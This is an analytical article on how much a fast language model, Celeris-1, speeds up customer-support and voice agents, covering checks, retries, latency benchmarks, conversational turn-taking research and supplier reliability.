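The most reliable checks are ordinary programs that run a test, validate a data format or look up whether an order number exists. Such a program can't easily decide whether a reply follows the company's refund policy. A second model call can try, but the same model may misread the policy in the same way, and retrying doesn't fix that kind of error.

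Retries add little time, even with a slower model. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a ten-step task needs about half an extra step on average, which adds just over a second with GPT-5. Checking adds more because it applies to every step. If each check is another model call of the same length, checking adds 1.6 seconds to Celeris-1's total and 20 seconds to GPT-5's. Speed is therefore most useful for checking, provided the checks are good.

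Another option is to generate three answers and take the majority. If errors are random, this raises a step's accuracy from 95% to 99.3%. But if the model sends a certain kind of ticket to the right one of two departments only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only 35% of the time. Price also matters more than speed for voting, since a slow model can generate all three answers at once.

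Some steps are unsafe to repeat. A system that retries a refund after a timeout may pay the customer twice, because the first request may have gone through. Such steps have to be checked before they run, and the software has to record what it has already done.

Cerebras reports that OpenCall, a company that makes phone agents, used the speed of Cerebras's service to run long chains of checks during calls, and that customer satisfaction rose from 7.5 to 9.4. This is a supplier's account of its own customer's success. OpenCall also cut its overall latency by 90%, so the checks may not be why satisfaction rose. Still, a company found this use of speed worthwhile, though it was not using Celeris-1.

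### Valiopt's customer-support test

In Valiopt's customer-support test, Celeris-1 took an average of 110 milliseconds to return a complete response, 46% less than the 204 milliseconds GPT OSS 120B took on Cerebras's specialised chips. Valiopt sent the same input to every service and made three requests in each testing interval. It reused the set-up from *Optimizing for speed*, its earlier 24-hour comparison of hosting companies.

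Valiopt doesn't give the length of the answers, but they must have been short. At the speed in Celeris's long-answer test, Celeris-1 could generate at most 179 tokens in 110 milliseconds, even with no network delay. Valiopt also doesn't state how much reasoning it allowed GPT OSS 120B, so some of the 204 milliseconds may have been spent on reasoning that Celeris-1 didn't do.

The larger omission is evidence of accuracy. Valiopt says that Celeris-1's capabilities matched those of GPT OSS 120B in its testing, but it publishes no scores, example questions or error counts. A 110-millisecond response doesn't help a customer if it gives the wrong refund policy. Valiopt sells benchmarking and model selection, so it benefits from showing that the choice of supplier matters. This gives it no obvious reason to favour Celeris over Cerebras, and the response times are plausible.

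Most customers would not notice a difference of 94 milliseconds in a text chat. The gap between hosts was much larger in Valiopt's earlier test, where the slowest took over ten times as long as the fastest to run the same model. Moving from a slow host to either Celeris or Cerebras would therefore matter far more than choosing between the two.

Small time savings per call are more useful when one reply needs several model calls. Salesforce describes an earlier version of Agentforce, its customer-service agent, that made four calls before replying, one of them to check the answer. Saving 94 milliseconds on each call would make the reply less than 0.4 seconds faster. Salesforce reports that it cut latency by 70% by redesigning the system, so a company with a slow bot may benefit from reducing the number of calls as well as speeding up each one.

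### Pauses in conversation

Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put the typical gap between speakers in conversation at about 200 milliseconds, although producing speech takes over 600. Listeners must therefore start planning a reply before the other person has finished. In a study of answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages, cited in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the average gap ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. A newer study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 59 milliseconds.

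The language model causes only part of the delay in most voice agents, which also have to decide that the caller has finished, turn speech into text, and turn the reply back into speech. Without those steps, a response in 158 milliseconds would sound natural. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) measured the full delay using agents that negotiated freight rates with a recorded caller. The median was 2.6 seconds for an agent built with the software framework Pipecat and 3.1 seconds for one built with LiveKit.

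In both agents, the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, took about 0.69 seconds to produce its first output. Speech recognition took about 0.23 seconds but rarely lengthened the wait, because it ran while the agent was deciding whether the caller had finished. That decision usually took the LiveKit agent 0.58 seconds, but in 31% of responses it waited until its 2.5-second limit.

Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with a model that answered in 158 milliseconds would cut the Pipecat agent's median wait without a tool call from 1.8 to 1.3 seconds, still about six times the usual gap between speakers in human conversation. Tool calls added roughly another second, part of which was probably a further model call that a faster model would also shorten. Celeris-1 would save no time at the 0.73 seconds that Artificial Analysis measured in November, though that average includes much longer prompts than a phone agent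 normally needs.

Speech synthesis can take as long as the language model. In *Voice-Light* (2026), an experimental agent, the median time was 502 milliseconds to decide that the speaker had finished, 336 milliseconds for the language model to produce its first word, and 444 milliseconds for synthesis to produce its first sound. The median total was 758 milliseconds, less than the sum of these stages, because the agent can start preparing its answer before it has decided that the speaker has finished. The figures are rough because the test involved one person and 36 responses.

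Waiting for silence can account for most of a voice agent's delay. In *VISAGENT* (2026), it took 0.8 of an average 1.05 seconds, so even an instant model could remove at most a quarter of the delay.

Once a voice agent starts talking, faster generation helps little, because people speak at roughly three or four tokens per second and GPT-5 already generates about 69. Speed matters more if the agent checks its whole reply before speaking. Not counting the initial wait, a 40-token reply takes GPT-5 about 0.6 seconds to write and Celeris-1 about 0.02, so Celeris-1 would leave much more time for the check.

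A faster language model can't correct an agent's transcription errors. Popoca Moran and colleagues found errors in about 13% of the sums of money that the Pipecat and LiveKit agents transcribed, compared with 3% for GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that listens and speaks without separate stages. An agent could read each amount back to the caller to check it, but that takes seconds of speech no matter how fast the model is.

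### What an agent is allowed to do

The freight tests also show the danger of letting an agent act without confirming what the caller meant. When the recorded caller said "ok" while the agent was still talking, the Pipecat agent registered an agreement in 3 of 15 calls and the LiveKit agent in 2 of 15. Requiring the caller to explicitly confirm the price would be a better remedy than a faster model, which could have closed the same unwanted deals sooner.

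Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, says of Celeris-1 that "faster inference does not settle what agents may do." Ashley accepts that speed has practical value, since twenty chained calls take a minute at three seconds each but six seconds at 300 milliseconds each. But Ashley thinks this only removes the excuse that automation is too slow, and that a company still has to decide which actions an agent may take on its own.

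Those decisions affect the time saved. If an employee takes a minute to approve a refund, the ten-step task takes 67 seconds with Celeris-1 and 85 with GPT-5. Requiring approval only for large refunds would keep most of the speed, but the company would have to accept some mistakes on small ones.

### Customers and failures

By early December 2026, no named customer using Celeris-1 in production and no detailed user complaint had come to light. Inception said in its Mercury 2.5 announcement that dozens of enterprises were using Mercury 2 in production, in search, voice and coding products. Celeris may still have customers, since the model is less than five months old and companies rarely announce which model sorts their support tickets. Without a named customer, though, the claim about new uses still rests on calculations and tests.

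No major outage has been reported, but a short failure at a small supplier could easily go unreported. The best evidence on reliability is the 1.9% failure rate that Artificial Analysis recorded in early December, which includes timeouts and requests that Celeris refused because of rate limits. A multi-turn session counts as one request and fails if any call in it fails, so the failure rate for single calls may be lower.

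Every service in Valiopt's earlier test returned occasional errors, so a support or voice system needs a fallback whichever supplier it uses. The fallback for an open-weight model such as GPT OSS 120B can be the same model at another host. Celeris is the only provider of Celeris-1, so its customers need a different model as their fallback, and they need to test their prompts and checks on both models.
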